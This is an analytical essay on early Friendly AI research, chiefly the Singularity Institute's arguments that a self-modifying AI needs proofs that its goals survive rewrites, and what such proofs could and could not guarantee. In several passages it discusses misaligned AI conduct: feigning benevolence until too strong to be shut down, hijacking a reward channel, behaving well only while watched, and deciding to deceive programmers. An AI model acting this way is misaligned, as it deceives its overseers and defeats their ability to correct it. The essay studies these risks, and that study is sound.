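# What early Friendly AI researchers expected mathematical proofs of goal stability to buy

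## What did the Singularity Institute want to prove, and why?

From about 2005 to 2013, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in California, argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would need mathematical proofs that its goals survive each rewrite. The institute's researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how to build such an AI. Their case for proof depended on what they expected the AI to be like and on a fairly narrow idea of what the proof would cover.

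Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. Yudkowsky wrote much of its early theoretical work. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that the institute first planned to build a safe advanced AI itself and later turned to the dangers of AI built by others, though Burden et al. could not determine when. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). It had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organisation that had bought its annual conference in December 2012. Burden et al. date the name change to 2012, the year of the sale. The institute also handed its rationality training to another organisation, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org*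 (2013) describes a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Much of what its researchers wrote about proof therefore comes from before they had a proper research programme.

"Friendly AI" was the institute's own term, and its definition shifted from behaviour to motive. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as the field concerned with getting helpful and harmless actions from any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defined it as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". The argument about proof concerns the later sense, in which a Friendly AI is a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way.

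Proof played no part in the 2001 version of Friendly AI. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* contains a "Law of Pragmatism", according to which any form of thinking that has a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. By 2005 Yudkowsky was defining Friendliness as something to be proved. Burden et al. note that he has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so the demand for proof is better read as a change of mind than as a founding doctrine.

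### A program that rewrites itself

The idea behind the demand for proof goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself. The institute called an AI built to do this a "seed AI". Self-modification here means that an AI changes its own code or builds its successor. The difference matters little to the argument, because in both cases one program determines what the next one will be.

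The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already written a crude self-modifying program called Eurisko. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb, some of which worked by splicing and altering the code of others. Yudkowsky described it as, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI. Many of the altered rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and carried on. This was acceptable because Eurisko had no power over anything and its mistakes did little harm.

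The institute expected a seed AI to be different on both counts. Its 2001 glossary defines a "hard takeoff", in which a mind goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over days or hours. Yudkowsky and colleagues were more careful in 2010, granting that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate and that an AI might face diminishing returns after the easy improvements. They still thought a fast rise likely, partly because they took software to be the bottleneck. If so, by the time somebody wrote the right program, there could already be enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

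Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a critic of the institute, summarised its position in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He wrote that, in the institute's view, the AI would be so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from reshaping the world to suit its goals, so those goals had to be ones people could live with. Watching how the AI behaved while it was still weak would not show whether its goals were good. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI with bad goals has a reason to imitate a benevolent one until it is strong, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. The 2001 glossary calls the feared event a "catastrophic failure of Friendliness", meaning an error that makes the AI stop wanting to be Friendly and also disables whatever would have repaired the error.

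The last element of the picture is that people would design this AI and understand the design. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly, yet engineers routinely make chips that multiply. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) attributed this to engineers deliberately sticking to designs they can understand, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. He warned against creating an AI by gradually accumulating algorithms that happened to work, with no one knowing why the whole system behaved as it did.

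Burden et al. recount that the leading AI systems since about 2012 have been neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights to fit examples, and no programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line. The institute's proofs required a readable design with the goal written down in it, and training does not produce one.

### What it means for a goal to stay the same

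An AI has goal stability if its goals stay the same after it modifies itself. To see how this could fail, suppose a program runs a large greenhouse, and its goal is to keep every bed between 18 and 24 degrees. It rewrites itself to run faster, and the new version checks the average temperature of all the beds instead of checking each bed in turn. On an ordinary day the two versions act identically. But the new version would treat its goal as fully met if half the beds froze and the other half overheated, as long as the average was 21.

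The next rewrite makes things worse, because the new version judges proposed changes by its own goal, which is now the average. By that measure, saving fuel by letting the north side freeze is an improvement, and restoring the old check is a waste of effort. The original goal no longer affects which changes are made, and no later version has any reason to bring it back.

The institute's researchers thought that a capable AI would, in most cases, refuse to alter its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to. They argued that most goals protect themselves in this way, "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". The greenhouse program fails this condition because it made a change for speed and failed to predict that the change would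 also give it a new goal. The institute was therefore less worried that an AI would decide to abandon its goals than that it would lose them by mistake, and a proof was meant to guard against such mistakes.

They had a further reason for singling out changes to code. When an AI tries something in the outside world and fails, it can usually revise its beliefs and try again. If it makes a bad change to the part of the program that holds its goals, it may no longer try to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined perhaps a million changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to go badly wrong. But code runs on a chip, which is about as predictable an environment as people have ever made, so exact reasoning seemed to have a chance in the one place where the risk was concentrated.

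It is not always clear which changes count as self-modification. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a technical paper on the problem, one reader remarked that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another replied that a calculator changes its memory with every key press but still follows the same rules, and that only a change to the rules should count. This distinction works for a program with fixed code and separate data, but commenters immediately found cases that were hard to classify, such as a fixed program that runs another program inside itself and lets that one change.

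### Persistence, goodness and outcomes

A proof about an AI's goals could show that the goals persist through self-modification, that they are good, or that the world will turn out well. The institute ruled out the third, which people tend to imagine when they hear "provably Friendly AI."

The Singularity Institute's usual example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. No one could have learned from inspecting Deep Blue's program that it would win, because that also depended on Kasparov. But they might well have learned that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it was likewise possible to strongly guarantee what an AI would try to do, given what it knows, without guaranteeing that it would succeed.

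From early on, the institute treated whether a program's goals are good as a separate question from whether they persist. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) gave what he called a technical definition of Friendliness as an invariant (a property that stays true through every change) that one can prove a self-improving program obeys. He divided the work into four problems. The first two, which concern persistence, are to find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible and to build a program that proves it will keep to a given one. The other two are to find a dependable way of turning a human intention into an invariant and to intend something good in the first place. A program could solve the persistence problems perfectly even if its makers had failed at the other two.

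Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose invariant is to maximise the signal on its "reward channel", which its designers think of as a big green button they press when they are pleased. The AI might alter the channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which is easy to increment. The counter still fits the formal definition of a reward channel, so the theorem would still hold but be useless to the designers. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could eventually also check the translation from intention to invariant, by examining how its fallible programmers arrived at it, but he wrote that he was still working out how.

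*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addresses what the goal should be. It proposes, roughly, that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The choice of goal is more pressing if the goal will persist. An AI that kept the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, as the 2010 paper observes. A fixed goal that refers to people's considered wishes is attractive because it leaves room for those wishes to improve.

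The institute wanted to prove that an AI would keep the same goal when it modified itself. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes MIRI's main focus as working out how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and that very probably pursues the same goal afterwards.

### How engineers prove a chip correct

The institute had an existing method in mind. Later in his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky pointed to processor makers, who face a milder version of the same problem because a chip may have 155 million transistors and cannot be patched after it ships.

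Formal verification means proving that a program or chip meets a precisely written requirement, called a specification. Warren Hunt, a computer scientist who has spent decades proving hardware designs correct, gives a very simple example in *Industrial Use (of ACL2) for Hardware Verification* (2021). An engineer must design a circuit that doubles a number. The specification is that for an input *i* the output is 2*i*. The engineer feeds the number into both inputs of an ordinary adder, which computes *i* + *i*. A few lines of algebra show that *i* + *i* = 2*i* for every number. Formal verification uses a formal proof, which derives the result from stated axioms by fixed rules, so that a computer can check every step.

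Proof has a clear advantage over testing even for the adder itself. A 64-bit adder takes two 64-bit numbers, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Hunt reports that his tools compare the equations of the design with those of the specification in less than a second.

Whole processors can also be verified, at least small ones. Around 1990 researchers formally described what each instruction of a 32-bit processor, the FM9001, should do, formally described its circuitry, and then used a machine to prove that the circuitry does what the instructions require. LSI Logic manufactured the chip, and extensive testing found no errors. For large commercial chips, engineers usually verify only the critical parts. Kaivola and Kohatsu, in *Proof Engineering in the Large*, describe how Intel verified the division and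 square-root unit of the Pentium 4 by combining human-guided theorem-proving with fully automatic checking of the low-level steps. Yudkowsky liked this division of labour. People cannot reliably read a proof of billions of steps, and the theorem-provers of 2006 could not find such proofs alone, but an AI might have both the inventiveness to find them and the patience to check them, and could apply both to its own code.

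The chip case applies less well to AI in two respects, the first of which is the specification. The published manuals for the x86 processors in most laptops and servers exceed 4,000 pages, and Hunt says they are nowhere near enough to build a working chip from, because the manufacturers keep thousands of further requirements private. His group's own formal specification runs to 60,000 lines. Nobody disputes what a chip is for, but an equally exact statement of an AI's goal would have to be written by people who disagree about what it should say.

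The other concerns who does the proving. Engineers verify a chip from outside, with separate tools. A self-modifying AI has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions by proof, and it cannot check all of those proofs in advance. It could approve the successor if it could show that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. But if both use the same formal system, that means proving within the system that the system's own proofs are reliable, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks that. Löb showed that if a system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

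Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, and in a 2013 paper they showed some technical ways around it for agents that reason by strict logic. For agents that reason with probabilities, as any real-world AI must, they had only a very crude extension and left the main problem open. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by comparing the problem to chess, arguing that a recipe for perfect play on an infinitely fast computer is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot give even that recipe does not yet understand the game well enough to build a real player.

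## What did the researchers say a proof would and would not give?

Yudkowsky's remarks on the 2013 paper were about how far the mathematics had progressed. He had already discussed what a finished proof would be worth in a September 2005 mailing-list message. A 2014 note to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes the message at length. "The critical property of proof in an axiomatic system is not that it's certain," he wrote, since the axioms might contradict one another without anyone knowing.

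He valued formal proofs because they do not become less reliable as they get longer. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, a proof with ten thousand steps is as safe as one with ten. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so "there are no independent sources of failure," as he put it. Any remaining doubt is about the axioms or whatever checks the steps.

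Further proofs cannot remove doubt about the axioms a proof starts from. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky also needed slightly more than consistency, because the axioms have to be true of the thing they describe. An engineer could start from a consistent but mistaken description of how a transistor behaves and validly derive that a faulty chip works.

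In the message, Yudkowsky was also tentative about feasibility. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe. Engineers can prove a design correct because people choose the lemmas, the intermediate results that break a long proof into parts short enough for a machine to prove. He hoped that an AI could prove its own rewrites correct in a similar way, provided it was at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician. He admitted that this might be as hard as building a human-level AI, but building an AI was already the plan.

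In the same month, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, later one of the institute's best-known critics, also recommended verification. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, Goertzel (2005) thought that formally verifying software looked like a prerequisite for safe AI, because otherwise a bug might stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly in practice. He pointed to a programming framework that accepts several grades of evidence for a claim about a program, from the programmer's word through automated tests to formal proof. He was worried about ordinary bugs in a program written by people, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a program rewriting itself many times.

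### The book chapter

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a draft chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008, brought the comparison between self-modification and chip verification to a wider audience. Yudkowsky was answering the worry that an AI might make a mistake while editing itself. He wrote that a formal proof can run to ten billion steps and still be "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps".

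In 2005 the figure was ten thousand steps, on the condition that the axioms were consistent. The sentence in the chapter omits that condition, so someone who read about the idea only there would learn that a proof can be very long without becoming less trustworthy, but not that the consistency of the axioms was still open to doubt.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky called having an AI verify its own changes "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals", which leaves room for other ways. "Knowably" matters because an AI's goals could happen to be stable without anyone having good reason to believe it. A proof would supply that reason. Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't imply that an AI without proofs would go wrong.

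### "Provably correct"

Yudkowsky was less careful in his blog posts. In October 2008 he wrote about "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what the proof would cover. In a comment that month he described a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December he imagined programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence creating a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI. MIRI later acknowledged that all these passages could have confused people.

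The wording matters because it changes what the proof covers. In the comment and the December post, the proof covers changes the AI makes to itself, which is the narrow idea of goal stability. "Noncatastrophic" is narrower still, since it would allow a harmful change as long as the harm was not disastrous. But "provably correct Friendly AI" applies the proof to the whole machine, so a newcomer would naturally think somebody intended to prove the AI safe.

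Some readers readily took it that way. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that he was not ready to build an AI and had to stop. One commenter objected that the same reasoning could justify delaying any technology, even the water-wheel, until it was "provably, 100% safe", which would never happen. Another joked that a novelist who thought a bad novel could destroy the world would first have to demonstrate mathematically that the book was "infallibly Great". A third asked how Yudkowsky could be certain of the hardware, even if he could predict everything his code would do. He posted the essay on 30 September, before the October phrases, so some readers probably already held the strong reading, and the phrases gave them something to quote.

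In the same discussion, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov gave a much weaker reading of provable safety. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued for making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it would still probably kill everyone, because the alternative was an AI that almost certainly would. Nesov replied that a plan known to have, say, a better than 1% chance of success already counts as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps a poor one. He called it "'provably' safe, with 1% chance", and thought people should use it if disaster were otherwise 99.9% probable.

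Nesov later stressed that the word "know" was essential, and that a plan does not qualify if, for all anyone can tell, it might work. On his account, "provably" contrasts with having no idea of the odds, and does not mean that the odds are good. Yudkowsky praised one of Nesov's replies in the thread, joking that somebody seemed to be channelling him. He probably meant this reply, though Nesov had posted more than once.

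The stronger reading was the one that spread. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (March 2010), Goertzel presented "provably Friendly AI" as Yudkowsky's own name for the problem. Goertzel preferred "provably steadfast" AI, meaning AI that keeps its initial goals as it improves itself, which was closer to what the institute wanted to prove. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel attributed to the 2006 chapter the idea that designs could be "in some sense 'provably Friendly'", whether through mathematics or through very tight argument. The qualification "in some sense" is fair but leaves the sense unspecified.

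### The post of October 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, tried to settle this question in a post on mathematical proofs dated 3 October 2013. Yudkowsky and a colleague, Louie Helm, gave him feedback on it. Muehlhauser started with cryptography, where "provably secure" is a standard term that he considered misleading.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number. Mathematicians assume that such factoring is hard but have not proved it, so Rabin's theorem shows that the system is secure only if they are right. Muehlhauser added that a system's formal requirements can overlook something an attacker can do, and that the proof can contain a mistake. He gave examples of each from published cryptography.

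Muehlhauser wrote that people can never be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness "captures everything we care about", or that their formal reasoning is free of errors. MIRI therefore held that no AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, even if researchers appeared to have solved every known open problem in the field.

These errors need different remedies. If the greenhouse program proves only that its rewrites keep the average temperature in range, the theorem may be true while half the plants freeze. The specification was wrong, so no amount of checking the proof would have saved them. If the specification covers every bed but a slip in the reasoning lets through a rewrite that ignores the north side, the supposed theorem is false, and a more careful check of the proof could catch the mistake. Muehlhauser thought specification would be much harder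 for friendliness than for security or ordinary safety, because it requires a lot of philosophy, which he considered people notoriously bad at.

Muehlhauser's list for AI includes nothing like Rabin's unproved assumption, though a proof about an AI would also need assumptions, such as that the chip carries out its instructions as described. A mistake about the chip could be called a specification error, but the label is awkward because the AI's makers might know exactly what they want from it and still be wrong about the hardware.

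Muehlhauser wrote that a proof could offer "more confidence than we could otherwise have, all else equal". The condition "all else equal" matters because if designers could only complete a proof by choosing a simpler and worse statement of the goal, the AI with the proof might be more dangerous than one without it. He also described proofs as a useful complement to testing, a subject that came up again later that month when MIRI talked with Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei.

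Two of the post's footnotes narrow the claim further. In one, Muehlhauser reported that MIRI staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people often misunderstood them. He could not find Yudkowsky using that exact phrase, and thought that if Yudkowsky had used it, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. A year later a reader sent in the passages from 2005 and 2008, and Muehlhauser added them to the footnote. Nobody had yet found "provably Friendly" in Yudkowsky's writing, but "provably correct Friendly AI" is so close that the critics' mistake was easy to make.

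Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) used similar language in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenging scientists to build systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". In this wording, the proof concerns keeping the values, and how anyone would establish that they are the right ones is left open.

In his other footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI did not expect to be able to verify an entire AI, or to need to. One possibility was that early advanced AIs would have several layers, with a controlling layer at the top designed to suit formal proof. In an AI that ran a greenhouse, for example, the top layer might decide which vents to open, while a lower layer judged from camera images whether any plants had frost on them. A proof might show that the top layer never chooses an action it predicts will freeze a bed of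 plants, but it would not show that the prediction is right, because that depends on the images and on the unverified program that interprets them.

### Two claims in one slogan

Muehlhauser summarized MIRI's message about Friendly AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work" and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The first claim is more cautious than the second, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

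The cautious sentence expresses the hedged view, that proofs of goal stability remove some kinds of error and lower the risk without making it zero. The other expresses the necessity claim, that a self-improving AI would almost certainly go wrong without such proofs. Either claim can be true when the other is false. If, to use invented figures, a design has a 40% chance of turning out well without a proof and a 60% chance with one, only the hedged view is right. If the chance is zero either way, perhaps because nobody can write a decent specification, only the necessity claim is right, because the proof has not lowered the risk.

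They also lead to different decisions. Someone who holds only the hedged view will treat proof as one safety measure among several, and will ask whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. The necessity claim makes that question almost pointless. Write *P* for "someone proves the AI correct before it starts to improve itself" and *W* for "it turns out well". In general,

Pr(*W*) = Pr(*P*) × Pr(*W* given *P*) + Pr(not *P*) × Pr(*W* given not *P*).

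Under the necessity claim, the last factor is about zero, so the second term disappears. The chance of a good outcome then cannot be higher than the chance of getting a proof in time. If that chance is one in five, and half of the proved designs turn out well, the overall chance is one in ten. Testing an unproved design does nothing to improve it. An organisation that accepted the necessity claim could therefore admit that its proofs might fail and still put them at the centre of its plans.

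Muehlhauser argued at length that even mathematics does not deliver certainty, but his post gave no argument for the claim that every unproved design will fail. That claim was a forecast that nobody had proved, and "definitely" is a strange word for it in an essay about the limits of mathematical certainty. The reasoning was probably Yudkowsky's. He had written in January 2013 that an AI might modify itself a billion times, so it must not run a separate risk of corrupting its goals each time.

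The necessity claim also fits poorly with the footnote about layers. If only the controlling layer needs a proof, an AI can work even though most of it has no proof, and "it" in the slogan has to refer to a part of the machine. MIRI could consistently have claimed that an AI will fail unless someone verifies the layer that holds its goals. That claim is more plausible than the slogan, but it holds only if the goals can be put in their own layer.

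Three years earlier, a critic, Goertzel (2010), had described the institute's position in milder terms in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. In his rough reconstruction, an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly architecture will probably improve very fast, and this will then probably produce a superhuman AI whose values do not suit people. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but did not accept the premises. His version multiplies two probabilities. If each were 80%, the chance of disaster by this route would be 64%, which is alarming but well short of "definitely".

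### Was the hedge a retreat?

MIRI may have adopted the hedged view because its critics forced it to. In January 2013 a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, warned that a future friendliness proof "may simply be wrong". Nine months later Muehlhauser conceded the same point on MIRI's behalf.

The dates count against this. Yudkowsky's message saying that proof does not give certainty is from 2005, five years before Goertzel's essay and more than seven before the LessWrong post. He had also argued against certainty in general in *Infinite Certainty* (2008), where he said he was not absolutely sure even of that argument. He quoted Rafal Smigrodski's remark that once a person gives a proposition a probability of 1, nothing they learn afterwards can undo it. Smigrodski applied this to the mathematics behind probability theory itself, so it should also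 apply to a proof about a computer program.

In October 2008, the same month he wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI", Yudkowsky said in *Ethical Injunctions* that he had seen "many ways to screw up an AI goal system design". He proposed that an AI still under development should shut down automatically, without recalculating, if it ever concludes that deceiving its programmers is right. Such a conclusion probably means that something has gone wrong with its goals. The AI would keep this rule through its own rewrites. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know the mathematics for it and called it only a dream.

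The emergency shutdown rule is some evidence that Yudkowsky did not expect proof to guarantee good goals, since a person who expected that would have little use for the rule. But the AI in this example has unfinished goals, so he might have expected to need the rule only during construction. The 2005 message is better evidence because it is about what proof itself can do.

But the doubt in that message was narrower than the doubts in the 2013 post. In 2005 Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that the axioms were inconsistent. He raised the danger of a bad specification elsewhere that year, with his example of an AI that takes over its own reward signal. He said much less about mistakes in the proof, presumably because he expected machines to check the steps. The closest the 2013 post comes to a new concession is Muehlhauser's plain statement that the formal reasoning might contain errors.

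The caveats were also hard to find, so it is hard to blame critics for missing them. Yudkowsky's clearest statement was on a mailing list. The book chapter repeated the claim about long proofs without its condition, and the blog posts used "provably correct" with no explanation. Even Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, added the 2005 message to the post only after a reader pointed it out, although Yudkowsky had given feedback on the original.

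So the hedged view looks more like a late correction to how the institute talked than a retreat in what Yudkowsky believed, and the critics probably deserve some credit for it. The claim that proof was necessary, however, grew stronger over time. In 2006 Yudkowsky called proof "one way" an AI might stay stable, and by December 2008 provable self-modification was the only way he could see. That still left open the possibility that someone else would find another way. The 2013 slogan, which was Muehlhauser's wording and not Yudkowsky's, ruled this out with the words "It definitely won't work."

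## Which kind of error was a proof supposed to remove?

Yudkowsky gave the reasoning behind "It definitely won't work" in a January 2013 comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. The post had discussed "heuristic" safety measures, which probably help although nobody can prove it. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to avoid a pattern of risk in which every self-modification brings a new chance of warping the AI's goals. Over a billion modifications, he wrote, the combined chance comes to nearly 1, and anyone who fails to deal with this is "100% doomed". He argued that exact methods might remove the risk at each step, because an AI starts out by changing itself inside a chip, which behaves very predictably. He was not seeking perfect safety, and accepted that an AI built this way could still fail for other reasons.

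He called the chances "conditionally independent". Roughly, this means that once you know the facts that all the changes share, such as whether the specification is right, you can't learn anything more about the next change from the success of the first thousand.

### A billion small risks

Suppose each change has a chance *p* of corrupting the goals. One change leaves them intact with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* changes in a row all leave them intact with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one corruption is therefore

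1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a billion changes, this gives:

| Chance of corruption per change | Expected corruptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 1,000 | practically certain |
| one in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| one in ten billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| one in a hundred billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| one in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of the goals surviving every change is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. That error rate would be excellent for most software changes, but it is far too high here.

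Yudkowsky overstated the case when he wrote that "any" independent chance of failure per change comes to about 1 over a billion changes. Any fixed chance above zero does make failure almost certain if the changes go on forever. Over a billion changes, however, a one-in-a-trillion chance per change is tolerable. The argument therefore shows that each change must be extraordinarily reliable, but not how to achieve that.

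In this passage Yudkowsky asked for "crisp approaches" and did not mention proof. One crisp approach that needs no proof is to copy the goal file bit for bit and compare the copies. But what the file means depends on the rest of the program. In the greenhouse, the goal might still read "every bed between 18 and 24 degrees" while rewritten sensor code reports the average temperature as each bed's reading. Comparing the files would miss this change, but a proof about the whole rewrite could rule it out.

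### A risk taken once

Suppose the program proves each rewrite safe, and all the proofs rely on the same axioms and specification. Let *q* be the chance that either contains an error. If neither does, every proved rewrite is safe, so the total risk is about *q* whether the program rewrites itself once or a billion times. If each of *n* rewrites also carries an independent risk *p*, the total is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The institute hoped that proofs would bring *p* to zero, or close enough, and leave only *q*.

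This is also why Yudkowsky thought, in his 2005 message and his book chapter, that a formal proof stays reliable however long it gets. If a person writes and checks a proof by hand, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip is about 1% over ten steps and 99.995% over ten thousand. When a computer checks a formal proof, the chance of a slip at each step is practically zero. The proof could still be wrong because of a false axiom or a faulty checker, but short proofs carry that risk too.

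That is slightly idealised. A longer proof will probably use more of the axioms and more of the checker's code, so it is more likely to rely on a faulty part of either. Memory chips also occasionally flip a bit, which adds a new risk at every step, though rechecking the proof on other machines makes that risk negligible. One reader of Yudkowsky's comment worried that a flipped bit in the AI itself could change its goal even if the proof about its program was perfect.

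A more serious limitation is that *q* is a one-time risk only while the axioms stay the same. If the greenhouse program acquires humidity sensors, its proofs need a description of how the sensors behave, and that description may be wrong. If the program keeps adding equipment, each addition brings a new *q*, and the formula for repeated risks applies again. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for changes that stay inside the chip.

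The damage can also grow with each update even when the probability of an error stays the same. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. In a version with 100 tasks, a test counts a task as solved only if the program finishes within a time limit. The original program solves all 100 tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. The test score rises by one, so an automatic check approves the update, while the number of tasks the program can really solve falls by one. After 50 updates, the program scores 50 and can solve only 50 tasks. The designers' one mistake was the time limit, and each update makes its effects worse without any random errors. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

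### When the risks do not add up to 1

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every change. If the chance at the *k*-th change is *p*ₖ, the total risk is at most *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …, and this sum can stay small even if the changes never end. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the series δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], where δ is the total risk that the designers will accept. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, which after *n* changes is δ × [1 − 1/(*n* + 1)]. If δ is 1%, the first change may carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.17%, and the thousandth about one in a hundred million, and the total never reaches 1%. Wu and colleagues note that a nonzero error rate at every step doesn't make eventual failure certain, and their bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

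The chance has to fall quickly. If it falls only as 1% divided by *k*, the sum of the chances grows without limit. The total risk reaches about 19% after a billion independent changes, and failure is certain in an endless run.

In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the program adopts a change only if the new version beats the current one in a statistical test, and each test is stricter than the last. Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose δ is 5%, the new version really is ten percentage points better, and the designers want a 90% chance of accepting it. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 trials are enough for the first test and about 13,400 for the billionth. An improvement a tenth the size needs a hundred times as many trials.

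Wu and colleagues also measured what happens without strict tests. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method and adopted any change that passed a quick check on eight examples. At one of two accuracy levels, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. A constant risk of about 3.6% per round would give the same figure, so even a small error rate per round can affect most runs after 40 rounds. The figure includes changes that made no difference, so many of them may have been harmless.

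This method avoids the accumulation of risk without formal proofs, but only for things a test can measure. On any ordinary day, the greenhouse program that checks the average would score as well as the one that checks every bed. An AI that behaved well only because people were watching would also pass. For hidden changes of goal, *p* could in principle fall, but statistical testing alone would not show that it had.

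In his arithmetic, Yudkowsky also treats a corruption as permanent. Suppose instead that at each later change something restores the goals with probability *r*. Then, over many changes, the goals are corrupt for a fraction *p*/(*p* + *r*) of the time. If *p* is one in a million and *r* is one in a thousand, that is about 0.1%. Each corruption would last for about a thousand changes on average. Whether people could tolerate that depends on how much harm the AI could do in the meantime, and the institute expected that it could do a great deal.

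The AI would probably not make the repairs itself, because it would be judging them by its corrupted goals. Yudkowsky discussed built-in alarms in the same exchange and accepted them as a fallback. He valued them because they might reveal early that an entire approach was unsafe, so that people could abandon it. He expected careless developers to correct the visible problem and carry on, which he considered suicidal. He also pointed out that an alarm has to survive the AI's rewrites of itself, which requires the AI to prefer being suspended and examined when the alarm goes off. He called designing such a preference a hard open problem. An alarm inside the AI therefore depends partly on the goal stability it is meant to protect. An alarm that the AI cannot alter would avoid this problem, but it may not be possible to build one.

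Errors with a common cause accumulate more slowly than independent errors. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI's method of rewriting itself is fundamentally bad, in which case every change corrupts the goals, and otherwise no change ever does. Each change then has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, but the chance that the goals are corrupted after a billion changes is also only one in a million. If the errors were independent, corruption would be practically certain. Yudkowsky's argument excludes the common-cause case with the word "conditionally". Using proofs deliberately creates much the same situation, because it concentrates the possible errors in a few places that every change shares.

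Finally, the AI may not make that many changes. Twenty changes with a one-in-a-thousand risk each give a total risk of 2%. If *q* is 5% and unproved changes carry a risk of one in a million each, proof is the safer choice only after about 51,000 changes. Yudkowsky did not derive his figure of a billion changes, and the institute's 2010 paper had used a hypothetical million. An error rate of one in a billion gives a total risk of 0.1% over a million changes, compared with 63% over a billion. An AI that improved through a few dozen big redesigns would have far fewer chances for error, though each redesign would probably be riskier than a small edit.

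I think the arithmetic strongly supports the need for proof in an AI that makes a huge number of changes, can't recover from a corruption and has no way to reduce the risk per change quickly. It doesn't show that every unproved design fails.

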